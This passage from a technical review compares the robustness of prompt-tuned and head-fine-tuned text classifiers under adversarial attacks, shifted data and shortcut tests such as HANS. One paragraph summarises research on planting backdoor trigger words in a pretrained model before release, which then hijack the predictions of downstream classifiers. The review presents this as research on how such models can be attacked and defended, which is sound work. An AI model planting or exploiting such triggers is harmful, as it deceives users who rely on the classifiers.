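| 2.7 billion | 92.0 | 93.7 | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 94.1 | 94.2 | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| 13 billion | 94.3 | 94.3 | 15.0% | 16.4% |

In the two smallest models, attacks succeeded about 8 percentage points more often with the new head than with the language-model head. From 1.3 billion parameters upwards, the difference was at most 1.4 points. In the small models, the gap in accuracy under attack was smaller than the gap in attack success, because the models with a new head were more accurate on ordinary reviews. At 125 million parameters, accuracy under attack was 66.4% with the language-model head and 62.2% with the new one. At 13 billion, it was 80.2% and 78.8%.

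All the models in the 2023 experiment were small, so its results may not apply to models with billions of parameters. If the OPT pattern is general, the choice of head matters mostly for small classifiers like RoBERTa-base.

To explain the gap, Yang and colleagues suggest that their attack works better on a small output layer. They do not attribute the gap to random weights. Part of the attack, an algorithm called DeepFool, estimates the shortest way across the boundary between classes. A two-output head has one boundary, while a language-model head scores every word in the vocabulary and so has many. If they are right, the gap is partly a property of the attack, and a search that doesn't use gradients might find a smaller gap.

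This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The new head had the same two outputs in every model, so the attack should have had the same advantage at 13 billion parameters as at 125 million. If the attack was finding better directions in models with a new head, it would probably have needed to replace fewer words in them, but it replaced more at five of the six sizes (4.8% of words against 3.7% in the smallest model).

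The random-head hypothesis doesn't obviously explain the shrinking gap either, because Malladi and colleagues' theory implies that the initial error from a random head stays large however wide the network is. Larger models may have pretrained features that need less correction, but nobody measured the features in this experiment.

The training method could matter too. Yang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. This limits how training can change the features, so it might also limit any damage from a random head. In two prompted OPT models, they found that using LoRA changed the attack success rate by less than half a percentage point. They don't report the same check for models with a new head, where LoRA should make a difference if the random-head hypothesis is correct.

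The comparison of heads covers only IMDB, a two-class task with long texts. The paper gives one figure for each model and no spread over training runs, so gaps of about a point could be noise. It also gives two different attack success rates on IMDB for the largest model in the T5 family, 66.0% in one table and 47.5% in another. The 8-point gaps in the small OPT models are probably real, but we can't tell from one dataset how general they are.

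### Differences between model families

The T5 results also suggest that the choice of head matters little compared with the choice of model. T5 gives every answer as text, so it needs no new head, but in the main IMDB results, attacks on it succeeded between 64% and 95% of the time, compared with 16% to 32% for OPT with a new head. Some of this difference may come from the attack, since T5 processes text differently, but the results still show that a pretrained output layer doesn't guarantee robustness.

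Attacks succeeded more often against Flan-T5 than against T5 at three of the four smaller sizes. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 with extra training on more than a thousand tasks, many of them phrased as instructions. Under the objective-mismatch hypothesis, this training should have made the model more robust, because it resembles the task of answering a question about a review. Yang and colleagues suspect that the extra training included data similar to IMDB, and that this made the influential words easier for the attack to find.

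Nookala and colleagues also varied the model, using only LM-BFF with 64 examples per class. On SST-2, the smallest ALBERT scored 34.2% on adversarial text, a relative drop of 60%, and the largest scored 54.1%, a relative drop of 42%. They describe the same trend on MNLI, a task with three classes, but by their figures the relative drop there was 37% for the smallest model and 39% for the largest. All of these models used prompts, so we can't tell from them whether the gap between heads changes with size.

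The type of model mattered even more. With the same method, RoBERTa-large scored 58.8% on the adversarial SST-2 texts, while BERT-large scored 29.9%, far below chance. BERT-large did this poorly even though it used its pretrained head to fill in a blank.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have attacked matched models that differ in whether they use a new head or prompts, so the OPT results are the most recent of this kind. Newer work on types of classifier has looked at other risks, including privacy. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that training a classifier to model its input text as well as the label can make it easier to tell whether a particular text was in the training data.

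### Frozen models with their own head

If the damage comes from changing pretrained weights, a model whose weights never change should avoid it. Prefix-tuning can test this because it freezes the whole network, including the language-model head, and trains only a few vectors placed in front of the text at every layer. These vectors steer the model towards giving the label as its next word.

Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, attacked a frozen GPT-2 that had 345 million parameters and used a prefix of ten vectors per layer. The attacks were a synonym search (PWWS), swapping letters for similar-looking ones, automatic paraphrasing, TextBugger, and a universal trigger, which is a short phrase the attacker puts in front of every text. The table gives accuracy in percent on SST-2 for this model and for training all the weights.

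| Input | Frozen model with a prefix | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.5 | 93.7 |
| Synonym search | 16.6 | 24.8 |
| Look-alike letters | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Paraphrases | 31.6 | 30.2 |
| TextBugger | 8.8 | 17.7 |
| Universal trigger | 5.1 | 23.9 |

The frozen model was very brittle, and it did worse than the fully trained one under every attack except paraphrasing. Neither a random head nor changed pretrained weights can explain this. The task also had a familiar form, since the model predicted the next word as it had in pretraining. Brittleness therefore has at least one other cause. One candidate, which the theory couldn't rule out, is that the pretrained features themselves are easy to disturb.

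Prefix-tuning freezes the weights, but the prefix changes the vectors the network computes with them, so the features that reach the head can still change. This makes it an imperfect test of what happens when the features stay the same. Prefixes are also hard to train. Yang and Liu needed 100 passes over the data, compared with nine for full fine-tuning, and they suggest that this difficulty contributes to the lack of robustness. The comparison varies how much of the model is trainable, so it doesn't directly test new heads in fully trained models.

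Yang and Liu also developed a defence that leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. It records the network's internal activity on training texts that the network classifies correctly. When new texts arrive, it adjusts a second prefix until the activity in the lowest three layers resembles the recorded activity. On SST-2 this raised accuracy from 16.6% to 50.4% under the synonym search, and from 5.1% to 85.7% under the universal trigger.

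This suggests that the frozen network still had much of the information it needed to classify the altered texts, and that the original prefix used it poorly. The gain may be smaller against an attacker who searches for altered texts while the second prefix is active. Even so, the result is some evidence that pretraining is not the only cause of the brittleness.

### Weaknesses inherited from pretraining

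Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, tested whether prompt-tuned models inherit the pretrained model's flaws. They searched for short phrases that disrupt the pretrained RoBERTa-large when it fills blanks in ordinary text, then inserted these phrases into the inputs of classifiers fine-tuned from the same model. During the search, they did not use data from the classifiers' tasks or query the classifiers.

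The six tasks included detecting fake news and hate speech. The prompt-tuned models learned from 16 examples per class, or 64 for the two hardest tasks. For classifiers with a new head, Xu and colleagues adapted the search to look for phrases that move the CLS vector as far as possible. The table gives average attack success rates for phrases of five tokens. An attack counts as successful if any phrase in a small set changes a correct prediction.

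| Inserted phrase | Prompt fine-tuning | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| Phrase found on the pretrained model | 49.9% | 9.3% |

Average accuracy on ordinary text was nearly equal, at 83.8% with prompts and 82.9% with a new head. Phrases from the pretrained model fooled the prompt-tuned classifiers about half the time, but barely outperformed random words against classifiers with a new head. The 2023 experiment had the opposite result.

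At least in this setting, the prompt-tuned models were more sensitive to irrelevant words. Even random words fooled them two and a half times as often. The CLS vector, which RoBERTa's pretraining didn't train directly, may have been a poor target for the search, but that wouldn't explain the random-word result, which involved no search.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how far fine-tuning moves the features. In their plots, training with a new head shifted the CLS vectors drastically, while inserting a phrase barely moved them. Such large changes are damaging in Kumar and colleagues' theory, but here they helped protect the classifier by leaving it with little in common with the model the attacker had used to prepare. The weaknesses also carried over between pretrained models. Phrases found on RoBERTa-large fooled prompt-tuned versions of BERT-large about 41% of the time.

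These findings apply to an attacker who has the public pretrained model but can't query the finished classifier. An attacker who can query a classifier with a new head can search for its weaknesses directly, as TextFooler does. The results also come from small training sets, and the phrases became less effective when Xu and colleagues trained on more examples. A template with only a blank was more vulnerable than one that placed the blank within a few words of text.

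With a full training set, the inherited weakness might be much smaller. This could explain why the study's results differ from those of the 2023 experiment, in which the prompt-tuned models learned from all the available labels and were attacked with substitutions instead of inserted phrases. Xu and colleagues also tested a simple filter that deleted words that made the text less predictable to another language model. It reduced the attack's success rate on hate speech from 51% to 18%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 5 points.

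They also considered an attacker who tampers with the pretrained model before releasing it. Trigger words planted this way changed the predictions of prompt-tuned classifiers 99.5% of the time, and training on more examples did little to remove the effect. The filter didn't help much against these triggers either. Prompt fine-tuning therefore requires more trust in whoever supplied the pretrained model, although there was no matching test with a new head.

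### Models fine-tuned more than once

Many public classifiers start from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. Qin and colleagues used six attacks to compare ten pairs of earlier and later models from Hugging Face. In all eight pairs with a BERT-type design, which includes RoBERTa, the later model was less robust. The attack success rate rose by an average of 16.8 points according to the results section, although the abstract gives 12.6. In the two pairs based on ELECTRA, the later model was more robust.

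In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled version of this comparison. They trained some models directly on 600 examples of a target task, such as detecting gender bias, and trained others on 12,000 examples of a related task first. They then attacked both groups with TextFooler and a gradient-based method.

The extra stage usually made attacks more successful, even where it improved ordinary accuracy. The effect was smaller in larger models. Averaged over three target tasks, the attack success rate rose by 14% of its original value for BERT-base and 3% for BERT-large, and by 19% for RoBERTa-base and 13% for RoBERTa-large. Results were mixed with LoRA, which was used for models of 1.5 billion parameters or more.

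These studies bear on the random-head hypothesis, although they don't compare heads with prompts. All of Turbal and colleagues' tasks had the same two classes, biased and unbiased, so they could reuse the first stage's head in the second. If they did, the second stage started from a trained head, and random head weights can't explain the added brittleness. The models with the extra stage also saw 21 times as many examples, so they may have moved further from their pretrained state. That would fit a broader version of the feature-distortion argument, in which any long training on a narrow task does some harm.

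ELECTRA is pretrained differently from BERT. A small network replaces some words in a text, and ELECTRA learns to identify the replacements. Qin and colleagues suggest that this makes it more robust, because word-substitution attacks also replace words. ELECTRA's main network has no head that predicts words, so a classifier built on it needs a new head. If their explanation is right, the pretraining task may matter more for robustness than whether the head starts out random.

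The evidence for this is thin. It rests on two pairs of models, and in both the earlier model was already a classifier, so neither shows what happens when a pretrained ELECTRA gets its first new head. The attack texts are also a problem because they came from film and product reviews, while several of the models were built for other tasks, such as detecting hate speech or suicidal posts. Neither ELECTRA pair appears to classify review sentiment, so it is unclear what a correct answer would be.

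Kasa and colleagues provide some indirect support for the idea that training on corrupted text helps. One of the classifiers they trained from scratch was a diffusion model, which learns by restoring words in texts corrupted to varying degrees. In their larger networks, it withstood randomly deleted and replaced words better than the classifier with a linear head. But training on corrupted text doesn't always help, and the kind of corruption may matter, since their mask-filling classifiers did worse than those with a linear head, as described earlier.

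## Tests on shifted data and misleading cues

Feature distortion, the theory behind the random-head hypothesis, was meant to explain failures on data from new sources, not failures under attack, so tests on such data should be its most direct check. In language models, the results give it modest support. Prompt fine-tuning does better than head fine-tuning on texts from new sources, but mainly when labelled examples are few. Models fine-tuned with prompts also learn misleading shortcuts from their training data almost as readily as models with a new head.

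### Attacks, shifts and shortcuts

Accuracy under attack reflects the worst case near each input, whereas accuracy on shifted data is an average over texts that were not chosen to make the model fail. A model can therefore do well on most of those texts and still fail on a slightly altered version of almost every one.

A superficial cue is a feature that is correlated with a label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. If most negative reviews in a dataset contain "not", a model can score well by looking for that word. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists such shortcuts among the most important reasons why models fail on shifted data.

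A synonym attack changes the words but not the right answer, so it catches models that change their answer when they shouldn't. Many shortcut tests do almost the reverse, catching models that give the same answer when the words stay the same but the right answer changes. Making a model less sensitive to its input could therefore improve its results on synonym attacks and worsen them on these shortcut tests.

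Measurements also suggest that robustness to shifted data and robustness to adversarial attacks are separate. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested two methods based on adversarial training, RXF and FreeLB, in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. Neither noticeably improved accuracy on questions from new sources, although a later version of FreeLB clearly helped against synonym attacks in Raman and colleagues' 2023 experiment. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) ran several kinds of test on more than 20 models and concluded that some shifted test sets are of little use for measuring robustness, and that current attacks don't test it deeply either. A gain under TextFooler is therefore weak evidence of a gain on shifted data, and vice versa.

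### Sentiment classifiers on other people's reviews

Raman and colleagues tested models on shifted data as well as against attacks. They used five datasets of favourable and unfavourable reviews: SST-2, Amazon Polarity, IMDb, Movie Rationales and Rotten Tomatoes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from one dataset, tested it on all five, and repeated this for each dataset and each of three methods. The table gives average accuracy in percent, calculated from their results.

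| Test data | New head | LP-FT | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training (5 tests) | 91.3 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Other datasets (20 tests) | 86.7 | 87.4 | 89.2 |

On datasets other than the training dataset, prompts scored an average of 2.5 points higher than the new head and 1.7 points higher than LP-FT. They beat the new head in all 20 of these tests and LP-FT in 18. The paper reports smaller gains, 2 and 1.3 points, because its averages include the five tests on the training dataset. The three methods were almost equally accurate on that dataset, so better learning of the task can't explain the advantage of prompts on the others.

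Some of the 20 tests involve little shift. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes draw on the same collection of review sentences, and models trained on Rotten Tomatoes did better on SST-2 than on Rotten Tomatoes. But leaving out that pair barely changes the averages.

On BoolQ, LP-FT was as robust to the TextFooler attack as a single prompt, but in these tests it recovered only 0.8 of the 2.5 points. Raman and colleagues attribute the rest to alignment with the pretraining task. This remaining gap is the best support for the objective-mismatch hypothesis in their paper, but prompting also adds words to the input and takes the answer from a different position. The researchers mention using "the same template" for all the models, so it is unclear whether averaging over several templates contributed.

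Tomihari and Sato also tested LP-FT on shifted text. They trained RoBERTa-base on 3,000 Amazon reviews sorted into three classes, then tested it on tweets (SemEval), film reviews (SST-5), and Dynasent, a benchmark that includes sentences written to fool earlier models. The table gives accuracy in percent. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights frozen.

| Method | Amazon | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
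|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Head fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA, random head | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| LoRA, probed head | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

On the three shifted sets, LP-FT beat head fine-tuning by an average of 0.7 points, compared with 9.6 in Kumar and colleagues' image experiments. The 0.7-point gain is smaller than the usual variation between training runs. LP-FT protected the features as the theory predicts, but this evidently did little for accuracy. On the shifted texts, the features moved only a seventh to a tenth as far as in head fine-tuning, perhaps partly because the learning rate for LP-FT was a tenth as high.

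The LoRA results are stronger evidence against the random-head hypothesis. Starting LoRA from a probed head raised accuracy on Amazon reviews but lowered it on all three shifted sets, by about 3.5 points on average. Linear probing alone, which leaves the features unchanged, did worst on Dynasent and SST-5 and second worst on SemEval, although it had easily beaten fine-tuning under shift in the image experiments. The likely reason is again that RoBERTa's CLS features are too poor for the theorem to apply.

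### Models matched on ordinary accuracy

A model that does better on ordinary test data usually does better on shifted data too. Two studies therefore compared methods at equal accuracy on ordinary data, as Raman and colleagues did for attacks.

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared prompt fine-tuning with standard fine-tuning of BERT-base on sentiment and on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With few training examples, prompt fine-tuning was more accurate for the same number of labels and, on average, more robust at the same accuracy. Both advantages shrank as the training set grew, and had essentially gone by about 130 examples for sentiment and 1,000 for inference.

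Even with few examples, the advantage didn't appear on every test set. MNLI and SNLI are both collections of sentence pairs, with MNLI's drawn from many genres. Models trained with prompts on MNLI were no more robust on SNLI than equally accurate models with a new head.

This is hard to reconcile with Raman and colleagues' finding of a clear advantage for prompts on sentiment with 1,000 examples, using some of the same datasets. The choice of model may explain the difference. RoBERTa's standard head has a random dense layer that BERT's lacks, so BERT may have had less to gain from prompts. But that wouldn't explain why prompts also beat LP-FT, which has no random dense layer either. Liu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method and sample size, which makes it less likely that poor settings held one method back. Repeating their experiment on RoBERTa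 would show whether the model or the tuning matters.

Awadalla and colleagues studied question answering, in which the model has to find the answer in a passage. They adapted over 350 models to SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia, and tested them on 15 other datasets, including ones about news, medical articles and film plots. The standard method adds a new head that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage, while prompt fine-tuning adds no layers and trains the model to write the answer.

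Most of the models followed a single trend, in which accuracy on SQuAD predicted accuracy on other datasets. Models with a new head stayed close to this trend whether they had learned from a few examples or from all of them. Models that had learned from a few examples through prompts were more accurate on the other datasets than the trend predicted. The small number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because models with a new head showed no such gain when they learned from only a few.

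The advantage shrank with more data here too. In the GPT-type models that Awadalla and colleagues tested, robustness at a given accuracy fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024. It is less clear whether any advantage remained with the full dataset. Awadalla and colleagues describe prompt fine-tuning as generally more robust than fine-tuning with a new head, but the only prompt fine-tuned models they list as exceptions to the overall trend had learned from a few examples.

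The two studies had different results for models without fine-tuning. If fine-tuning damages what a model learned in pretraining, a model that hasn't been fine-tuned should be the most robust for its accuracy. This was true in question answering, but when Liu and colleagues prompted BERT-base without fine-tuning it, the model was no more robust than expected for a prompt fine-tuned model with the same accuracy, and sometimes less. The tasks and model sizes differ too much to tell which result is more typical.

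Awadalla and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large several times with different random heads and data orders. Robustness hardly varied, so the choice of random head doesn't seem to matter. All the heads were random, however, so the experiment didn't test whether a trained head would be more robust. Methods that freeze most of the pretrained weights, including LoRA, made no noticeable difference either, which is some evidence against attributing brittleness to changes in those weights.

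### A worked HANS example

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answer "yes" whenever the two sentences share their words, so in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* they built a test set called HANS to check.

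The premise "The president was advised by the doctor" entails the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president." If the premise is instead "The president advised the doctor," it still contains every word of the hypothesis, but the roles are reversed and the hypothesis no longer follows.

A prompt-tuned model would receive the altered pair as "The president advised the doctor? ___, the doctor advised the president." The candidate answers are "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction. On HANS, both "Maybe" and "No" count as non-entailment. A model that relies on shared words fills in "Yes" for both pairs, which is right for the original and wrong for the altered one.

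HANS contains 30,000 pairs, and the shortcut gives the right answer for exactly half of them. A model that always follows it scores 100% on that half and 0% on the other. Its overall score is 50%, the same as guessing, so the separate scores are more informative than the total. In one third of the pairs, the hypothesis uses words from the premise in any order, as above. In another third, it is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". In the rest, it is a complete clause from the premise, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

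The training data contain few examples that contradict the shortcut. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but only 261 such pairs with a different label. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with a new head. It did almost perfectly on the half of HANS that fits the shortcut and far below chance on the other half. Its accuracy was 0% on pairs where the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object.

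### Prompt-tuned models learn the shortcut too

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, asked whether prompts avoid this. They tested RoBERTa-large before fine-tuning, with only the prompt (zero-shot), and after fine-tuning on up to 512 examples per class. They paired each of three tasks with a test set in which shared words are misleading: HANS for MNLI, PAWS for QQP (recognising duplicate questions), and the Scramble Test for SNLI. The table gives median results, which are F1 scores for QQP and PAWS and accuracies in percent for the others. F1 combines the share of duplicates the model finds with how often it is right when it reports one.

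| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Prompt fine-tuning with penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| New head | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Prompt-based fine-tuning greatly improved results on the ordinary tests but lowered them on all three misleading ones. On the HANS pairs with shared words in any order, accuracy rose to 100% where the shortcut works and fell below 10% where it doesn't. The pretrained model evidently had some ability to tell such pairs apart and lost most of it during fine-tuning, even though it kept its original output head and still filled in blanks.

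Prompt fine-tuning scored higher than the new head on the misleading tests, by 2.2 points on HANS, 2.8 on PAWS and 0.3 on Scramble. It also scored 1.2 to 2.9 points higher on the ordinary tests, so the two methods weren't compared at equal accuracy. The choice between prompt and new head mattered much less than fine-tuning itself, which lowered the prompted model's scores by 8 to 22 points.

Utama and colleagues then tried to keep the model close to its pretrained state. They trained it to minimise

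*α* *L* + (1 − *α*) (*λ*/2) Σᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ★)²

where *L* is the usual error on the labels, *θ*ᵢ is one of the model's weights and *θ*ᵢ★ is its pretrained value. The second part grows with the square of the distance that each weight has moved, and *λ* sets its strength. The mixing factor *α* rises during training, so the penalty dominates at first and the labels dominate at the end.

The penalty recovered 5.4 points on HANS, 7.5 on PAWS and 5.3 on Scramble, and lowered scores on the ordinary tests by at most 1.6 points. This supports a broad version of the feature-distortion argument, in which fine-tuning overwrites useful knowledge. But the damage occurred in models without a random head, so random weights can't be the only source. Freezing the lowest 18 of the 24 layers helped on HANS and PAWS, but it hurt on Scramble and lowered MNLI accuracy by almost 8 points.

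The number of training examples mattered more than the length of training. With a fixed set of examples, performance on the misleading half of HANS dropped almost immediately and then levelled off, no matter how many more passes the model made. More examples made the model rely more on shared words. This is consistent with the studies of shifted text, where the advantage of prompts shrinks with more data.

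*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) found the same weakness with only 16 training examples per class. After prompt fine-tuning on MNLI, RoBERTa-large averaged 98.7% on the HANS pairs that fit the shortcut and 7.4% on those that contradict it. It answered "entailment" for both pairs about the president and the doctor. After training on SNLI, the averages were 91.3% and 31.7%. The second figure varied widely between training runs, as HANS scores often do.

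It is puzzling that so few examples are enough. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, and only 0.6% are of the kinds McCoy and colleagues counted, so a random sample of 48 would probably contain none. The model may generalise from pairs that share only some of their words. Or it may have a tendency from pretraining to fill in "Yes" between similar sentences, which a little training brings out. If so, fine-tuning strengthens a shortcut the model already had.

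Kavumba and colleagues also looked for cues in the hypothesis alone. They trained a RoBERTa classifier without the premises and treated the pairs it got right as containing a cue. On SNLI this classifier reached 71.9%, and the prompt-tuned model scored 82.2% on pairs with a cue and 67.1% on the rest. On MNLI the prompt-tuned model scored 69.5% and 38.6%, a gap twice as large. But the MNLI split is doubtful because the classifier reached 90.1%, about what RoBERTa-large achieves when it sees both sentences. A simpler hypothesis-only model in earlier work had reached 53.9%. If the premises were somehow included, the split only separates easy pairs from hard ones.

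Their last dataset was COPA, where the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event. To find cues, they shuffled the words within each answer and checked which questions RoBERTa could still solve. After training on 100 examples, the prompt-tuned model scored 87.9% on those questions and 54.2% on the others, where guessing would give 50%. But shuffled words still carry meaning, so some of the supposed cues may be legitimate evidence. When the questions were split by cues in the answers alone, the model scored nearly the same on both groups with up to 32 training examples.

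Kavumba and colleagues didn't compare the prompt-tuned models with models that had new output heads and were trained on the same full examples. Their results therefore show that prompts don't prevent shortcuts, but not whether prompts reduce them.

### What a matched objective leaves unmatched

These results contradict the strong form of the objective-mismatch hypothesis, which holds that a familiar kind of task is enough to preserve what a model learned in pretraining. A weaker form, in which the familiar task reduces the damage, is still possible, and the gains on shifted data with few examples are consistent with it. The shortcut tests add little support, because the prompted models were also slightly better at the ordinary task. These results don't rule out a benefit under adversarial attack, where models fail in a different way.

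Prompt fine-tuning also resembles pretraining less than it seems to. In pretraining, the model predicts many different words, and the right word for a blank depends on the grammar and meaning of the surrounding text. In prompt fine-tuning, the same blank appears every time, and the loss depends only on how the model scores two or three candidate answers. If shared words predict "Yes" in nearly all the training pairs, a model can lower that loss by relying on them, whichever head it uses.

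A closer match to the pretraining objective would require the model to predict the text as well as the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, 2025) tested this idea without pretraining. They trained a next-word model to predict whole texts, each preceded by a token for its class. To classify a new text, the model scores it once with each class token and picks the class that makes the text most probable. Because the loss covers every word, a model can't achieve a low loss by relying on a few cues.

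The test used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of particular groups of people. A model that predicts the text had 61.4% accuracy on the worst-served group, against 53.3% for an ordinary classifier, but its overall accuracy was only 79.8%, against 90.6%. Rebalancing the classes for an ordinary classifier gave 58.1% on the worst group and 90.1% overall. The result gives some reason to think that predicting the text reduces reliance on shortcuts, although the two kinds of model also had different designs. It can't show that matching the pretraining task helps, because the models weren't pretrained.

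Large models that answer through their existing output head also learn misleading patterns. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, with two methods that train it on preferences between answers. The researchers planted misleading correlations in either 10% or 90% of the training data. Performance was often worse at 90%, and no method was best throughout. The preference methods were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning, even though supervised fine-tuning is closer in form to next-word pretraining.

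## Experiments that change only the head's starting weights or only the objective

Most of the comparisons so far changed the head, the objective and the input text together. Experiments that change only one of these give less consistent results. In language models, adding random weights near the output can improve ordinary accuracy. In image models, starting with a better head or fine-tuning with the pretraining loss can improve accuracy on shifted data. However, a better starting head protects against attacks only if the pretrained features are already robust.

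### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. All runs used the same pretrained weights and training pairs, and differed only in the new head's random starting weights and the order of the pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on MNLI and on the HANS pairs where shared words, in any order, wrongly suggest entailment.

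| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, all misleading pairs of this kind | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| HANS, subject followed by a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| HANS, passive premise | 0 | 1 | 4 |

On MNLI, any two models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But on HANS, some runs almost always followed the shortcut, while others avoided it more than half the time. Each of the narrower HANS categories has 1,000 sentence pairs, so this spread is far too wide to be sampling noise. Every run failed on passive premises, however, so chance differences between runs don't explain all of the results.

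These differences are almost invisible in ordinary test scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on the paraphrase task MRPC. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but most of that variation came from the small size of the test set. With an unlimited test set, the standard deviation would be an estimated 0.21 points.

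The variation between runs on HANS also makes small differences hard to interpret. The misleading pairs with shared words in any order make up a sixth of HANS, and their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. That variation alone shifts a model's overall HANS score by about 2 points, as much as the lead Utama and colleagues found for prompts over a new head. RoBERTa-large, which they used, may vary less than BERT-base, but a gap of that size needs many runs to establish.

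The good and bad runs seem to have reached different solutions rather than better and worse versions of the same one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that these 100 models fall into two separate basins (regions of weight space where the loss is low), and that this split closely matches the one between good and bad HANS scores.

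### How much depends on the head's random weights

McCoy and colleagues changed the head and the data order together, so their runs can't show which one mattered. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) varied the two separately in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-large with every combination of 25 random heads and 25 data orders on each of three small tasks, and with every combination of 15 heads and 15 orders on SST-2, for 2,100 runs in total. The table gives standard deviations of the validation score in points. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, estimate the share of the variance that the head and the data order each explain by themselves, as 1 − (standard deviation with that factor fixed / standard deviation of all runs)².

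| Task | All runs | Head fixed | Order fixed | Variance from head alone | Variance from order alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 10% | 6% |
| RTE | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 9% | 6% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21% | 12% |
| SST-2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0% | 27% |

Fixing either the head's starting weights or the data order left nearly all of the spread in results. Dodge and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two contribute about equally, but most of the variance comes from particular pairings of a head with a data order and from any randomness that the experiment didn't control. The choice of head made no visible difference by itself on SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples, while the other tasks have fewer than 9,000.

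Some random heads were nevertheless better than others. One gave the best average on both CoLA and RTE, the second best on MRPC and the third best on SST-2. This would be very unlikely if the head's starting weights didn't matter. The output layer has only 2,048 weights, or 0.0006% of the model.

None of this tests the random-head hypothesis directly, because every head was random. If all random heads did the same damage, scores would hardly vary between them, even though a trained head might do much better. A wide spread shows that the outcome depends on chance, but not that random heads do worse on average than a trained head would. The HANS runs do show that a model can start with a random head and still rely on the shortcut much less than other models in the same set of runs.

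### Why some runs fail

When fine-tuned on small datasets, some copies of BERT-large do no better than a classifier that always gives the most common answer. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced most of these failures to the optimiser rather than the random head, which is a plausible cause because it is one of the few things that differ between runs.

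Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Both start at zero, so they are too small early in training. The standard version of Adam corrects for this by multiplying the step at time *t* by

√(1 − *β*₂ᵗ) / (1 − *β*₁ᵗ)

where *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how slowly the two averages change. BERT's developers left the correction out, and several popular software libraries copied them. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, the factor is 0.32 at step 1, 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. Without it, the tenth step is therefore more than six times as large as intended. Three passes over RTE take fewer than 500 steps, so on that task every step is too large.

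In the failed runs, the training loss stayed near the value for guessing, and the gradients in the lower layers shrank almost to nothing. The models also lost some of their ability to predict missing words. Mosbach and colleagues argue that the training failure caused this forgetting, rather than the reverse. The failed models hadn't learned the new task at all, and putting the pretrained weights back into roughly the top 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to restore word prediction.

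They also tested whether small datasets caused the failures. With only 1,000 training examples, many more runs failed, but the failures almost disappeared when they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset.

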